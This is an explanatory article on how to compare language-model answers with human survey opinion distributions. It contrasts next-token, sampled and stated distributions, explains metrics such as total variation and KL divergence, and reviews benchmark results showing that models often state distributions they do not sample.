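# Matching a language model to human opinion: token probabilities, sampled answers or stated distributions

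## What does it mean to match a language model to a distribution of opinions?

Most opinion surveys ask closed questions. Each respondent picks from a fixed list of answers, and the published result is the percentage who chose each one. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can be asked the same questions. Since about 2023, researchers have used polls to find out whose views a model's answers resemble. Some have also trained models to spread their answers over the options in roughly the same proportions as a population does. Such models could help survey designers try out a questionnaire on simulated respondents before paying for real ones.

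Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its target. Here the loss compares the human percentages with percentages taken from the model. The human percentages are fairly simple, but the model's can be taken in three ways: from the probabilities it assigns to the next piece of text, from how often it gives each answer over many runs, or from the percentages it writes down when asked for them. These can differ greatly for the same model.

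### The target, and why one answer misses it

The target distribution is the share of a population, or of a group within it, that chose each option:

target(i) = the sum of the weights w(h) of all respondents h who chose option i, with all weights adding up to 1

If every respondent has equal weight, this is a headcount. Polling organisations often supply unequal weights to correct for a sample that contains, say, too few young people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) builds such targets from Pew Research Center polls, for the US public as a whole and for 60 demographic groups.

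A model that gives one "best" answer can be far from matching a distribution of opinions. One cross-national survey question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, found that 41.2% of respondents in the USA, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia chose the strong economy, while the model they tested gave that answer a probability of 1.35%. Steering the model, by telling it whose answers to give, changed its answers but did not necessarily reproduce the spread of people's opinions. When asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, though about 31% of Russians chose that answer. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, compared with 42.1%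 of Russians who chose it.

Scoring a model on accuracy would favor one that never gives the minority's answer over one that reproduces the distribution of opinions. Suppose 70 people in 100 choose A and 30 choose B. A model that always answers A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that answers A in 70% of its runs and B in the other 30% agrees only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, behaved much like the first model. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option and expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden.

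### Putting a number on the mismatch

Write P for the target and Q for a distribution taken from the model. The simplest measure is total variation distance (TV), half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) and equals the share of answers that would have to change for Q to become P. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) average it over questions and groups in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*.

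Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, has two directions:

forward KL = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i))

reverse KL = Σ Q(i) ln(Q(i)/P(i))

Forward KL, from people to model, penalizes the model most for missing answers that people give. If people split 70/30 between A and B and the model always answers A, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is only about 0.36. Suppose instead that the model gives a third option, which nobody chose, 1% of the time and splits its other answers 70/30. Then reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is about 0.01. A reported KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret unless its direction is given. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), for example, reports reverse KL, from model to census.

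Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids the infinities by comparing P and Q with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2. It is the average of the KL divergences from P to M and from Q to M. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Durmus and colleagues score similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of JSD.

All of these measures treat the options as unordered boxes, and survey options often have an order. Santurkar and colleagues give the case where every respondent answers "A great deal". A model that always answers "A fair amount" and a model that always answers "Not at all" both have a TV of 1, though the first is obviously nearer. They use the 1-Wasserstein distance instead, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other when the options sit at 1, 2, 3 and so on:

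W = Σ |cumulative share of P up to option k − cumulative share of Q up to option k|

With four options, the two models score 1 and 3. Anyone using this method must decide how to treat answers that don't fit the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues leave out refusals and compare them separately, and they place a final "neither" at the average of the other options.

### How a model gets from a question to a word

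A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step it computes a score for each token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function turns those scores z into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), summed over all tokens u

T is the temperature, a setting the user can often choose. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same scores, the most likely token's probability rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 1.

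A decoder then picks a token. In ordinary sampling, it gives each token a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, draws a pseudo-random number in that interval, and picks the token whose share contains the number. A token with probability 0.2 therefore comes up about one time in five. Two common settings limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and this repeats until the reply is finished.

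This is why "the model's distribution" is ambiguous. The model computes a distribution over tokens at each step, and a researcher has to construct a distribution over opinions from it.

### The next-token distribution

The quickest construction uses a single step. The researcher writes out the question, labels the options A, B, C, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads the probabilities of those letters as the next token:

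option mass = p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + …

next-token(i) = p(label of option i) / option mass

Papers also call the result the log-probability distribution or the first-token distribution. The option mass is the total probability on the listed labels before rescaling. The remaining probability is on refusals, openings such as "Sure", and every other way a reply might begin.

Santurkar and colleagues brought this reading into opinion research by adapting prompts already used for multiple-choice knowledge tests. They tested nine models on their dataset, OpinionQA, which has 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls. Within months, Durmus and colleagues followed with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, and they also recorded the model's predicted probabilities for the answer options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues soon called the method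 the "de-facto standard methodology". It is attractive because one call per question gives the probabilities without sampling noise. However, Santurkar and colleagues had offered OpinionQA as a probe and warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately.

Reading an opinion from token probabilities also takes more decisions than the formula shows. The probability of one answer may be split across several tokens, so *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Commercial providers usually reveal only the most likely tokens, so researchers have to make up a value for any missing option. Santurkar and colleagues used either the probability left unaccounted for or the lowest probability on the returned list, whichever was smaller. *Representational Equality in Cross-country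 Value Simulation* (2026) still follows this convention with the top 20 tokens. When no option has a usable probability, it uses a uniform distribution, so the "model's opinion" is entirely an artefact of the method.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models lean towards whichever answer is labelled A, so they averaged the readings over different orders of the options.

Santurkar and colleagues checked how much total probability the models placed on the answer options before rescaling. They considered the values reasonable, typically at least 30% on average and notably higher in models trained on human feedback. But a total of 30% leaves 70% of the probability on replies that begin some other way, and the rescaled percentages don't show how those replies end.

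### The sampled distribution

The more literal construction is to ask the question many times, in separate calls, and count the final answers. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The sampled distribution adds these up:

sampled(i) = Σ P(reply), over all replies whose final answer is option i

If some replies don't end in an option, the researcher has to report their share or rescale the rest, as with the option mass. Nobody computes the sum over all possible replies directly, because there are too many. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 texts of 20 tokens. Researchers instead estimate the sum from repeated calls, which introduces sampling error. If the true split is 80/20, 200 calls give a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points.

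Researchers also need a way to determine which answer each reply gives. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that simple text matching classified only 55% of replies correctly. They labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a classifier that reached 99%.

The sampled and next-token distributions are guaranteed to match only if every reply is a single option label, the temperature is 1 with no trimming of the token list, and all the probability is on the options. Each option then corresponds to exactly one reply, so its sampled probability equals its label's next-token probability.

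Formatting and refusals are long-known causes of mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers. When an assistant opens with "Sure" or declines to take a position, its first token is not one of the answer options. Wang and colleagues compared the most likely option label with the answer in the written reply, and for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model released in 2023, the two differed on over 60% of opinion questions. Some of the disagreement came from the prompt. When the instructions contained a sample answer reading "Answer: C", C was the most likely option label at the first token about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 chat model, while its written answers were more evenly spread. These models are old and the percentages should not be applied to current ones, though the mechanism doesn't depend on a model's age.

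Lowering the temperature shifts sampled answers toward the majority. A 70/30 split over one-token answers becomes about 84/16 at temperature 0.5 and 100/0 at zero. Top-p sampling can remove a minority answer entirely, as when the split is 95/5 and top-p is set to 0.9. In longer replies, these settings affect every token, and their effect on the final answer is hard to predict.

Reasoning before the answer makes the largest conceptual difference. *Do Language Models Mix?*, a recent experimental study of how models randomise, puts the contrast plainly: with reasoning off the model answers in one token, and with reasoning on it generates many tokens first. The sum then runs over all the reasoning texts z that the model might write:

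sampled(i) = Σ P(z) × P(i given z), over all reasoning texts z

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) states that this quantity differs from the probability of the answer without thinking, and *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) calls the same sum the "answer marginal".

Reading the probabilities of the option labels after the reasoning has finished does not solve the problem. Suppose 70 of 100 reasoning texts argue for A and 30 for B, and each nearly settles the answer. A reading taken after any one of them will be close to 100/0 or 0/100, while repeated calls would produce 70/30. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about models that think at length, and its experiments read the first output token with thinking switched off. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks how the distribution over final answers changes as the reasoning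 text grows. Before the first word of reasoning, this distribution is the one that repeated calls would produce, and each further step conditions it on one particular line of reasoning.

### The stated distribution, and a string of answers in one reply

For the stated distribution, also called the verbalized distribution, the researcher changes the question. The prompt no longer asks for an answer but for an estimate of how a group's answers divide, and the model writes something like "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%":

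stated(i) = the percentage the model writes for option i

When a model states a distribution, it writes a percentage for each option, so the relevant tokens are digits rather than competing option labels. It may write "30%" beside an option that it would hardly ever choose itself. Because the percentages are generated text, they can differ between calls, and researchers need to report whether they used one reply or an average. A stated distribution is also closer to a report about people than to an imitation of them, which is part of its appeal and, for some uses, the objection to it. In the 2024 benchmark by Meister and colleagues, stated percentages came closer to the survey data than the models' other outputs did.

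Meister and colleagues also asked models to write 30 simulated answers in a single reply, as a string such as ABBAC continued to 30 letters. This is easy to confuse with sampling, but each letter depends on the letters already written, so a model that has produced seven As in a row can follow them with a B. In separate calls, the model has no access to its earlier answers, so a model that answers A in every call could still write a well-balanced string. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) accordingly classes a list of examples in one reply with descriptions of a distribution, and keeps one-answer calls separate. A 30-letter string is also a coarse estimate. Even 30 perfect draws from the true human distribution missed it by an average TV of 0.115 on the benchmark's questions.

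### A worked example

Suppose a question has two options, and the target is 70% A and 30% B. After reading the question, the model assigns next-token probabilities of 0.57 to A, 0.03 to B and 0.40 to other text. The two options have a combined probability, or option mass, of 0.60, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 95% A and 5% B. Over many separate calls at temperature 1, the final answers are 80% A and 20% B. When asked to estimate the population's answers, the model writes 65% A and 35% B.

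| Distribution | A / B | TV from target | Forward KL | Change needed in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 95 / 5 | 0.25 | 0.324 | down 25 points |
| Sampled | 80 / 20 | 0.10 | 0.028 | down 10 points |
| Stated | 65 / 35 | 0.05 | 0.006 | up 5 points |

These results are consistent with each other. Suppose that a reply beginning with a letter keeps to that letter, and that every other reply eventually reaches an option. The replies that begin with a letter then contribute 57 points to A and 3 to B. The remaining 40 points come from replies that open with a sentence, and 23 of them must go to A and 17 to B for the total to be 80/20. The model is far more one-sided when it begins with a letter than when it opens with a sentence, and the next-token reading measures only the replies that begin with a letter.

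The same loss function would lower the probability of A sharply for the next-token distribution, lower it moderately for the sampled distribution, and raise it for the stated distribution. The choice of measure also changes the strength of the correction. Next-token TV is five times the stated TV, but next-token forward KL is more than fifty times the stated forward KL.

A model's rescaled next-token distribution can match the target exactly while its sampled answers do not. Suppose the target is 70/30 and the model puts a probability of 0.42 on A, 0.18 on B and 0.40 on other text. The probabilities for A and B rescale to exactly 70/30. But if the replies that open with a sentence still split 23 to 17, the sampled answers split 65/35, and the model that gave A too often now gives it too rarely. The loss would also be zero if the model put 0.70 on A, 0.30 on B and nothing on other text, and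 then the sampled answers would match the target.

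## How far apart are the three distributions in one model?

The worked example used invented figures. Meister and colleagues measured real ones in 2024, and GPT-4's distributions were even further apart. When GPT-4 wrote down how a group's answers would divide, its percentages differed from the survey result by an average TV of 0.229. Its next-token distribution differed by 0.550. Guessing that every option is equally popular gives 0.363, so GPT-4's stated percentages reflected a fair amount of knowledge about public opinion, but its next-token probabilities were less accurate than that guess.

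### A coin with a known bias

A model can miss a survey result because it lacks information about how people answered, or because its answers don't reflect the information it has. Meister and colleagues began by ruling out missing information. They gave GPT-4 the probability that a biased coin would come up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If the prompt gives heads a 70% chance, the token "H" should have a probability of about 0.7. GPT-4's token probabilities were far from the ones in the prompt.

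The other two methods did much better. GPT-4 could state the coin's bias, which only required repeating a number. It could also write a string of 30 flips with about the right share of heads. But the probability of "H" changed from one position to the next within those strings, whereas it would have stayed constant if the flips were independent. The share of heads may be about right because the model can balance each flip against the earlier ones.

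### The same test on survey questions

With real opinions, the model has to recall or estimate the percentages. Meister and colleagues took 100 questions from OpinionQA on which American groups often disagree and 100 from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree. They also had 346 people each read summaries of 26 books from a New York Times list and rate from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read each book. The targets are the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats, women or the people of one country.

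The prompts steered the models in two ways. One was a plain description: "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." The other added five similar questions with the actual percentages of the group who chose each answer. The scores below are TVs averaged over both kinds of steering and all three datasets. Anthropic's two models have no next-token score because Anthropic did not give users token probabilities.

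| Model | Stated | One-reply sequence | Next-token | Next-token after temperature scaling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024) | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 | 35% |
| Claude Haiku (2024) | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 9% |

The last column is what Meister and colleagues call the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

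gap = (TV of the one-reply sequence / TV of the stated distribution) − 1

For GPT-4 the gap is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%. Because the gap is a ratio, it is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo's strings were less accurate than GPT-4's, but it has the smallest gap of the five models because its stated percentages were also poor. Claude Opus has the largest gap, partly because its stated percentages were the best.

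The table includes only the five models that could do the task. Llama 2 70B, an older open model, wrote usable percentages 97% of the time but a usable 30-letter string only 3% of the time.

Crowd workers, four to a question, made the same estimates for the American questions and the books and missed by 0.250. GPT-4 did better on those two datasets, missing by 0.204 with its stated percentages and by 0.237 with its strings. Meister and colleagues did not find this very encouraging. Earlier studies had shown that people judge the other party's opinions badly, and few social scientists would accept a survey whose respondents guessed what other people think.

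### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the next-token error comes from overconfidence, since the models tended to put nearly all their probability on one or two options. Temperature scaling can correct this by recomputing the option probabilities at a different temperature T. At T = 2, a 95/5 split becomes about 81/19, and the order of the options stays the same. With one value of T for each dataset and kind of steering, GPT-4's next-token error fell from 0.550 to 0.273, slightly below the error of its strings. GPT-4's token probabilities therefore contained much of the information in its stated percentages, in an exaggerated form. The comparison slightly favors the token method, because Meister and colleagues chose T using the true answers, which somebody simulating a new survey wouldn't have.

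For Llama 3 70B, scaling reduced the error only from 0.495 to 0.469. The fit itself looks doubtful, so this small improvement is weak evidence that Llama's probabilities put the options in the wrong order. A very high temperature makes any set of positive probabilities nearly even, so a well-chosen T should do at worst about as well as the uniform guess, which scored 0.363. On GlobalOpinionQA with steering by description, scaling raised Llama's error from 0.462 to 0.546, when T = 1 would have left it unchanged. No temperature can raise a recorded probability of zero, which might explain why scaling did worse than the uniform guess, but not why it did worse than no scaling. GPT-4's scaled scores on the books were also worse than a uniform guess, so temperature scaling may be able to do better than the table suggests for both models.

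The one-reply sequences have a different problem, which is that even 30 perfect draws have an average error of 0.115. A model that sampled perfectly from its own stated percentages could therefore still show a gap. Suppose the target is 50/20/15/15 and the model states 27/43/15/15, a TV of 0.23. Thirty independent draws from the stated percentages would miss the target by about 0.28 on average. That is more than 20% higher, a gap about the size of GPT-4's, even though the model sampled perfectly. With two options and the same initial error, the draws would add almost nothing to the error, because the chance errors mostly cancel out. A model can also deliberately balance its sequence, which makes it less noisy than independent draws. We can't tell from the averages how much of GPT-4's 21% gap is noise.

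Some of the gaps are too large for sampling noise to explain. On the book questions, with steering by description, Claude Opus missed by 0.285 when it stated percentages and by 0.483 when it wrote strings. Thirty independent draws over four options would add at most about 0.13 on average, less than the difference of nearly 0.2.

The books are a weak test of knowledge, however. Only about 18 people from each group rated each book, and the answers of 18 people typically differ from those of the wider group by roughly 0.15. With steering by description, no method beat the uniform guess's score of 0.223 on the books.

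Steering by example may also favour stated percentages, because the examples are lists of percentages. Consistent with this, adding the examples widened the gap in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Claude Opus on the American questions, the gap rose from 18% to 70%, because the stated error fell from 0.238 to 0.146 while the error of the strings fell only from 0.282 to 0.248. The examples can't fully explain the gap, because steering by description alone produced one in 14 of the 15 combinations.

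The results without steering fit less well with the idea that models are generally unable to sample. Meister and colleagues report these results for ten combinations of model and dataset, covering the American questions and the books. In about half of them, the strings came closer to the groups' answers than the stated percentages did. On the American questions, Claude Haiku's strings were off by 0.372 and its stated percentages by 0.427. The advantage of stated percentages seems to depend a good deal on the prompt naming a group to describe.

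The benchmark also lacks the sampled distribution, because Meister and colleagues did not make repeated, separate calls to the model. Jang, Kim and Lee made such calls in their 2026 study.

### When the first letter and the written answer disagree

Wang and colleagues put 414 OpinionQA questions to six chat models, with the options in ten different orders. The first letter and the written answer disagreed on over 60% of questions in the smallest Llama 2 chat model, compared with 13.3% in the largest.

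Refusals caused a good part of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer about half the questions, and the largest declined fewer than one in ten. On one set of moral questions from a general knowledge test, the smallest model refused every question in its written output, but its first-token probabilities still gave answers that could be scored. A considerable share of the mismatch had other causes. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six but did not eliminate it.

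Opinion questions have no right answer, so they can't show which of the two readings is better. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the general knowledge test. The four models it compared had mismatch rates from 10.2% to 56.8%, although the prompt asked for a single letter. Google's Gemma 7B, which had the highest rate, scored 30.2% by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers. It usually began its replies with the word "Answer:", so the letter came later. When the wording or the order of the options changed, the probabilities at that later position gave slightly more stable answers than the first-token probabilities, but the written answers were the most stable.

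These mismatch rates measure only how often the top answers differ when the model always writes its most likely next token, not how far apart the distributions are. A first-token split of 51/49 and a written-answer split of 49/51 count as a mismatch, while splits of 95/5 and 55/45 don't, even though they are much further apart. The studies show that the first letter can be a poor guide to a chat model's answer, but they don't measure the distance between the full distributions.

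### A comparison of eight methods

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, made a much larger comparison, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models. They described one real survey respondent at a time and asked the model to predict that person's answer. Then they averaged the predictions within subgroups, such as women or residents of one state, and compared the averages with the subgroups' actual answers.

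Three of the eight methods use token probabilities. The first reads them from the first token, as is usual, the second allows the model to produce only valid options, and the third takes the probabilities after the words "My answer is". In three others, the model fills in a fixed form with one option, with reasoning followed by one option, or with a percentage for every option. In the last two, the model answers freely and then converts its own text into one option or into percentages.

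The table shows how much each method changed the average TV distance from the human answers, compared with the first-token reading, after adjusting for the model and the option format. Negative numbers mean the method came closer to the human answers.

| Method | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, valid options only | +0.105 | +0.044 | −0.069 |
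| Token after "My answer is" | +0.049 | −0.120 | −0.202 |
| One option | +0.045 | −0.165 | −0.287 |
| Reasoning, then one option | +0.061 | −0.197 | −0.312 |
| Stated percentages | −0.028 | −0.219 | −0.296 |
| Free text, converted to one option | +0.072 | −0.174 | −0.306 |
| Free text, converted to percentages | +0.038 | −0.216 | −0.319 |

Stated percentages did best overall. When Ahnert and colleagues put all their surveys on a common scale, including a fourth on social and cultural change, this method was 1.43 standard deviations better than the first-token reading. The next two methods, free text converted to percentages and reasoning followed by one option, were each about 1.1 standard deviations better. But stated percentages came fourth on the 2025 German election, and their advantage over the first token on the 2016 US election was not statistically significant.

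Restricting the model to valid options, so that all the probability fell on them, hardly helped. Probability going to other text therefore can't be the main reason the first-token reading did badly here. Switching on built-in reasoning in Alibaba's two Qwen 3 models didn't reliably improve accuracy at the subgroup level either.

Methods that produce a single option did surprisingly well on the German elections, partly because each prompt describes a different person. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same description can produce varied answers across a subgroup. This source of variety is absent when every call uses the same prompt about "a group of Democrats". The results therefore support asking a model to state percentages, but they don't measure the knowledge-to-simulation gap of the earlier benchmark.

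### Models of 2026

Some later researchers have adopted stated percentages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used only these in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, a study of models up to GPT-5, citing the results of Meister and colleagues. This is practical, but a study with only one kind of distribution can't show whether the gap between kinds has closed.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated distributions, built from many separate calls to a model, with the percentages that the model states for the whole population. It covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5, released by Anthropic in July 2026, but does not measure next-token distributions. Its material comes from economic games and a personality questionnaire, so it concerns opinions only indirectly.

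The table gives Wasserstein distances from the human answers, with the simulated distribution first and the stated one second. The games use a scale from 0 to 100 and the questionnaire has five answer options, so the first row can't be compared with the other two.

| Information given for the simulated answers | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game only | 26.7 / 8.9 | 24.9 / 6.5 | 21.3 / 5.4 |
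| A person's demographics | 0.73 / 0.36 | 0.88 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.41 |
| The person's 49 other answers | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.44 |

The first row comes closest to the sampled distribution, because the prompt for a given game contains nothing about any particular person. All three models did at least three times better when they stated the distribution. Their moves in separate calls seem to have varied very little. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to share with another, all nine commercial models in the study had a simulated distance of exactly 25.8, most likely because each of them made the same offer in practically every call. However, explaining the rules and asking for a move is different from asking how people in general play. A model asked for a move may choose the one it considers best, so the whole difference can't be attributed to bad sampling.

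The order reverses in the third row, where all three models did slightly better when they simulated answers than when they stated percentages. For each simulation, the prompt contained 49 of a real person's 50 answers, and the model had to supply the missing one. The prompts therefore differed from person to person, while the stated percentages had to cover everyone at once.

Most of the general-purpose models in the study were more accurate on average when they stated a distribution than when they simulated one. Models that were good at one also tended to be good at the other, with a moderate Spearman correlation of 0.51 between their average ranks (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

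Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, is one of the clearest exceptions. It ranked second for simulated distributions and last for stated ones. Across the nine tasks that compare distributions, the standard deviation of its simulated answers was 93% of that of the human answers, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. On the games where the prompt gave only the rules, Centaur's simulated distance was 16.9 and its stated distance was 32.3.

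## Why can a model state a distribution that it does not sample?

Centaur simulated people well but described them badly, the reverse of most chat models. It learned from choices that people made in experiments, whereas chat models learn from examples of good replies and from ratings. This difference may explain why chat models can state a distribution that they do not sample. When a model is asked for percentages, it can give the same best reply every time, such as "70% A, 30% B". When it is asked to draw one answer from that distribution, it should answer A in about 70% of calls and B in the rest, but training that favors a single best reply pushes it towards answering A every time.

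### A 70% instruction and a 100% answer

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, by stating a target distribution in the prompt. They asked for one draw and repeated the call 200 times at temperature 1. When the prompt gave A a 70% chance and B a 30% chance, GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. The percentages affected only which option it chose every time. Another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 the other half, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided the excluded numbers, but it answered 1 every time instead of splitting its answers between 1 and 5.

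The next-token probabilities were just as lopsided. The scores that softmax turns into probabilities are called logits, and the gap between two logits, measured in nats, fixes the ratio between the two probabilities. Without the percentages in the prompt, A was 6.5 nats ahead of B. With them, the gap grew to 14.75, so an instruction to spread the answers made the model more one-sided. Even a gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one at temperature 1. The temperature that would bring those odds down to 70/30 follows from the softmax formula:

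p(A)/p(B) = exp(gap/T) = 7/3

T = gap / ln(7/3) = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 16.5

The measured gap of 14.75 requires a temperature of 17.4, and Jang and colleagues put the figure "near 17". OpenAI's interface allows a temperature of at most 2, at which a gap of 14 still gives odds of about 1,100 to one. A temperature of 17 would ruin the output anyway, because it flattens the distribution over the whole vocabulary. A token 50 nats behind A would keep about 5% of A's weight, and with tens of thousands of such tokens the model would hardly ever write A or B.

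No single temperature would fix every prompt either. For a 50/30/20 target, GPT-4o's top two options were 3.75 nats apart, so matching the target would need a temperature of about 7. For a five-option target that starts 40/30, the gap was over 16 nats, so the temperature would have to be at least 56.

Rewording the prompt didn't help much. Jang and colleagues tried seven other versions, including one that named the bias and one that showed 20 sample draws. Averaged over five targets, the total variation distance (TV) stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. It fell to 0.03 when they asked for percentages, or for a list of 20 draws in one reply. Those lists were hardly random draws, since ten lists for the same target had almost the same order. When they asked for a list of only one item, the TV was high again.

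As with GPT-4's biased coin, the prompt contained the target, so missing information can't explain the failure. But this also means that stating the target was partly copying, so the score of 0.03 is less impressive than it sounds.

The failure also varies between models. On the 70/30 target, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77% of calls, which is fairly close to 70%. GPT-5.4 still had a mean total variation distance of about 0.29 over the five targets, so it sampled poorly, but the phrase "cannot sample" in the paper's title is too strong.

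### What post-training changes

Jang and colleagues compared three small base models, which had only been pretrained, with their instruction-tuned versions on five targets. Mean total variation distance was higher for the instruction-tuned versions, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B.

OLMo-2's developers released a copy of the model after every training stage, so the stages can be compared. The base model's mean TV was 0.236. It rose to 0.321 after supervised training on example replies, to 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last increase is small, but a second run with a different random seed gave the same order.

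More training of any kind might do this. Qwen2.5-Coder is a useful control because it starts from the same base as the instruction-tuned Qwen model and adds trillions of tokens of pretraining without instructions. Its TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

The comparison between base and tuned models has a weakness, which is that the prompts differed. Base models saw three worked examples and tuned models saw an ordinary chat request. Jang and colleagues got around this by changing the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while keeping the prompt fixed. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, and then added back only a fraction of the difference:

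weights = base + fraction × (tuned − base)

A fraction of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 goes a quarter further than the developers did.

| Fraction of the update | OLMo-2, base to supervised stage: mean TV | Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned: mean TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
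| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The average probability of the most likely answer also rose during tuning, from 0.59 to 0.95 for Qwen. This is good evidence that the tuning itself causes the problem. But part of Qwen's original gap came from the prompt, since the tuned model scored 0.459 here and 0.540 with its usual chat format. The test also doesn't show which part of the tuning is responsible, and all these models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

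The base models also sampled inaccurately, so post-training seems to worsen an existing weakness rather than create it. All three base models missed both uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more. On the 70/30 target, however, the tuned Llama model did better than its base, with a TV of 0.02 against 0.15.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) supports the same conclusion without sampling noise. Ansari asked models for a random integer and calculated the probability of every possible answer from the token probabilities. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned one was further from uniform. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, with a range of 1 to 30, the TV from uniform was 0.135 for the base model and 0.966 for the tuned one. When Ansari started the tuned model's reply with "Answer: ", the number 17 had a probability of 1.000 to three decimals. Top-p trimming at 0.95 added a median of only 0.035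 to the TV, so the decoder is not the main cause of the distance from uniform.

### The harder test, on survey questions

In a test whose prompts contained no percentages, Jang and colleagues took 100 OpinionQA questions with five ordered answers and wrote 100 personas, each a one-sentence description of a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. They asked GPT-4o each question once per persona and pooled the answers, which differed from Pew's results by a total variation distance (TV) of 0.46. When a single call asked for the population's percentages instead, the TV was 0.22.

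The answers for one persona hardly varied. In a repeat test on 100 combinations of persona and question, 57 produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Fixed answers can still add up to a varied result if they differ between personas, as in the German election surveys. But variation is lost when different personas get the same answer. If each of 100 people has a 60% chance of choosing A, and the model answers A for all of them, a 60/40 split becomes 100/0.

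Jang and colleagues also built personas from the people who had answered each Pew question, in case the original personas were the problem. The error was 0.484, no better than before. The stated percentages were more accurate than the pooled answers even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages did worst, with an error of 0.339 compared with 0.494, so their advantage was not limited to questions the model knew well. The ranking was the same for three small open models.

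This is stronger evidence than the synthetic tests, but Pew publishes its results, and GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training. The 0.22 could therefore partly reflect memorized results, and GPT-4o might be worse at describing a new survey of a less studied population.

Some simulations need an answer from each individual, so population percentages are not enough. For these, Jang and colleagues vary the prompt from call to call, using one of four option orders, one of three phrasings and one of three positions for the persona. They call this Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, after Lisa Argyle, whose paper introduced the persona method. With the same number of calls, it reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36, or 21%, which closes slightly less than half of the gap in error between sampled answers and stated percentages.

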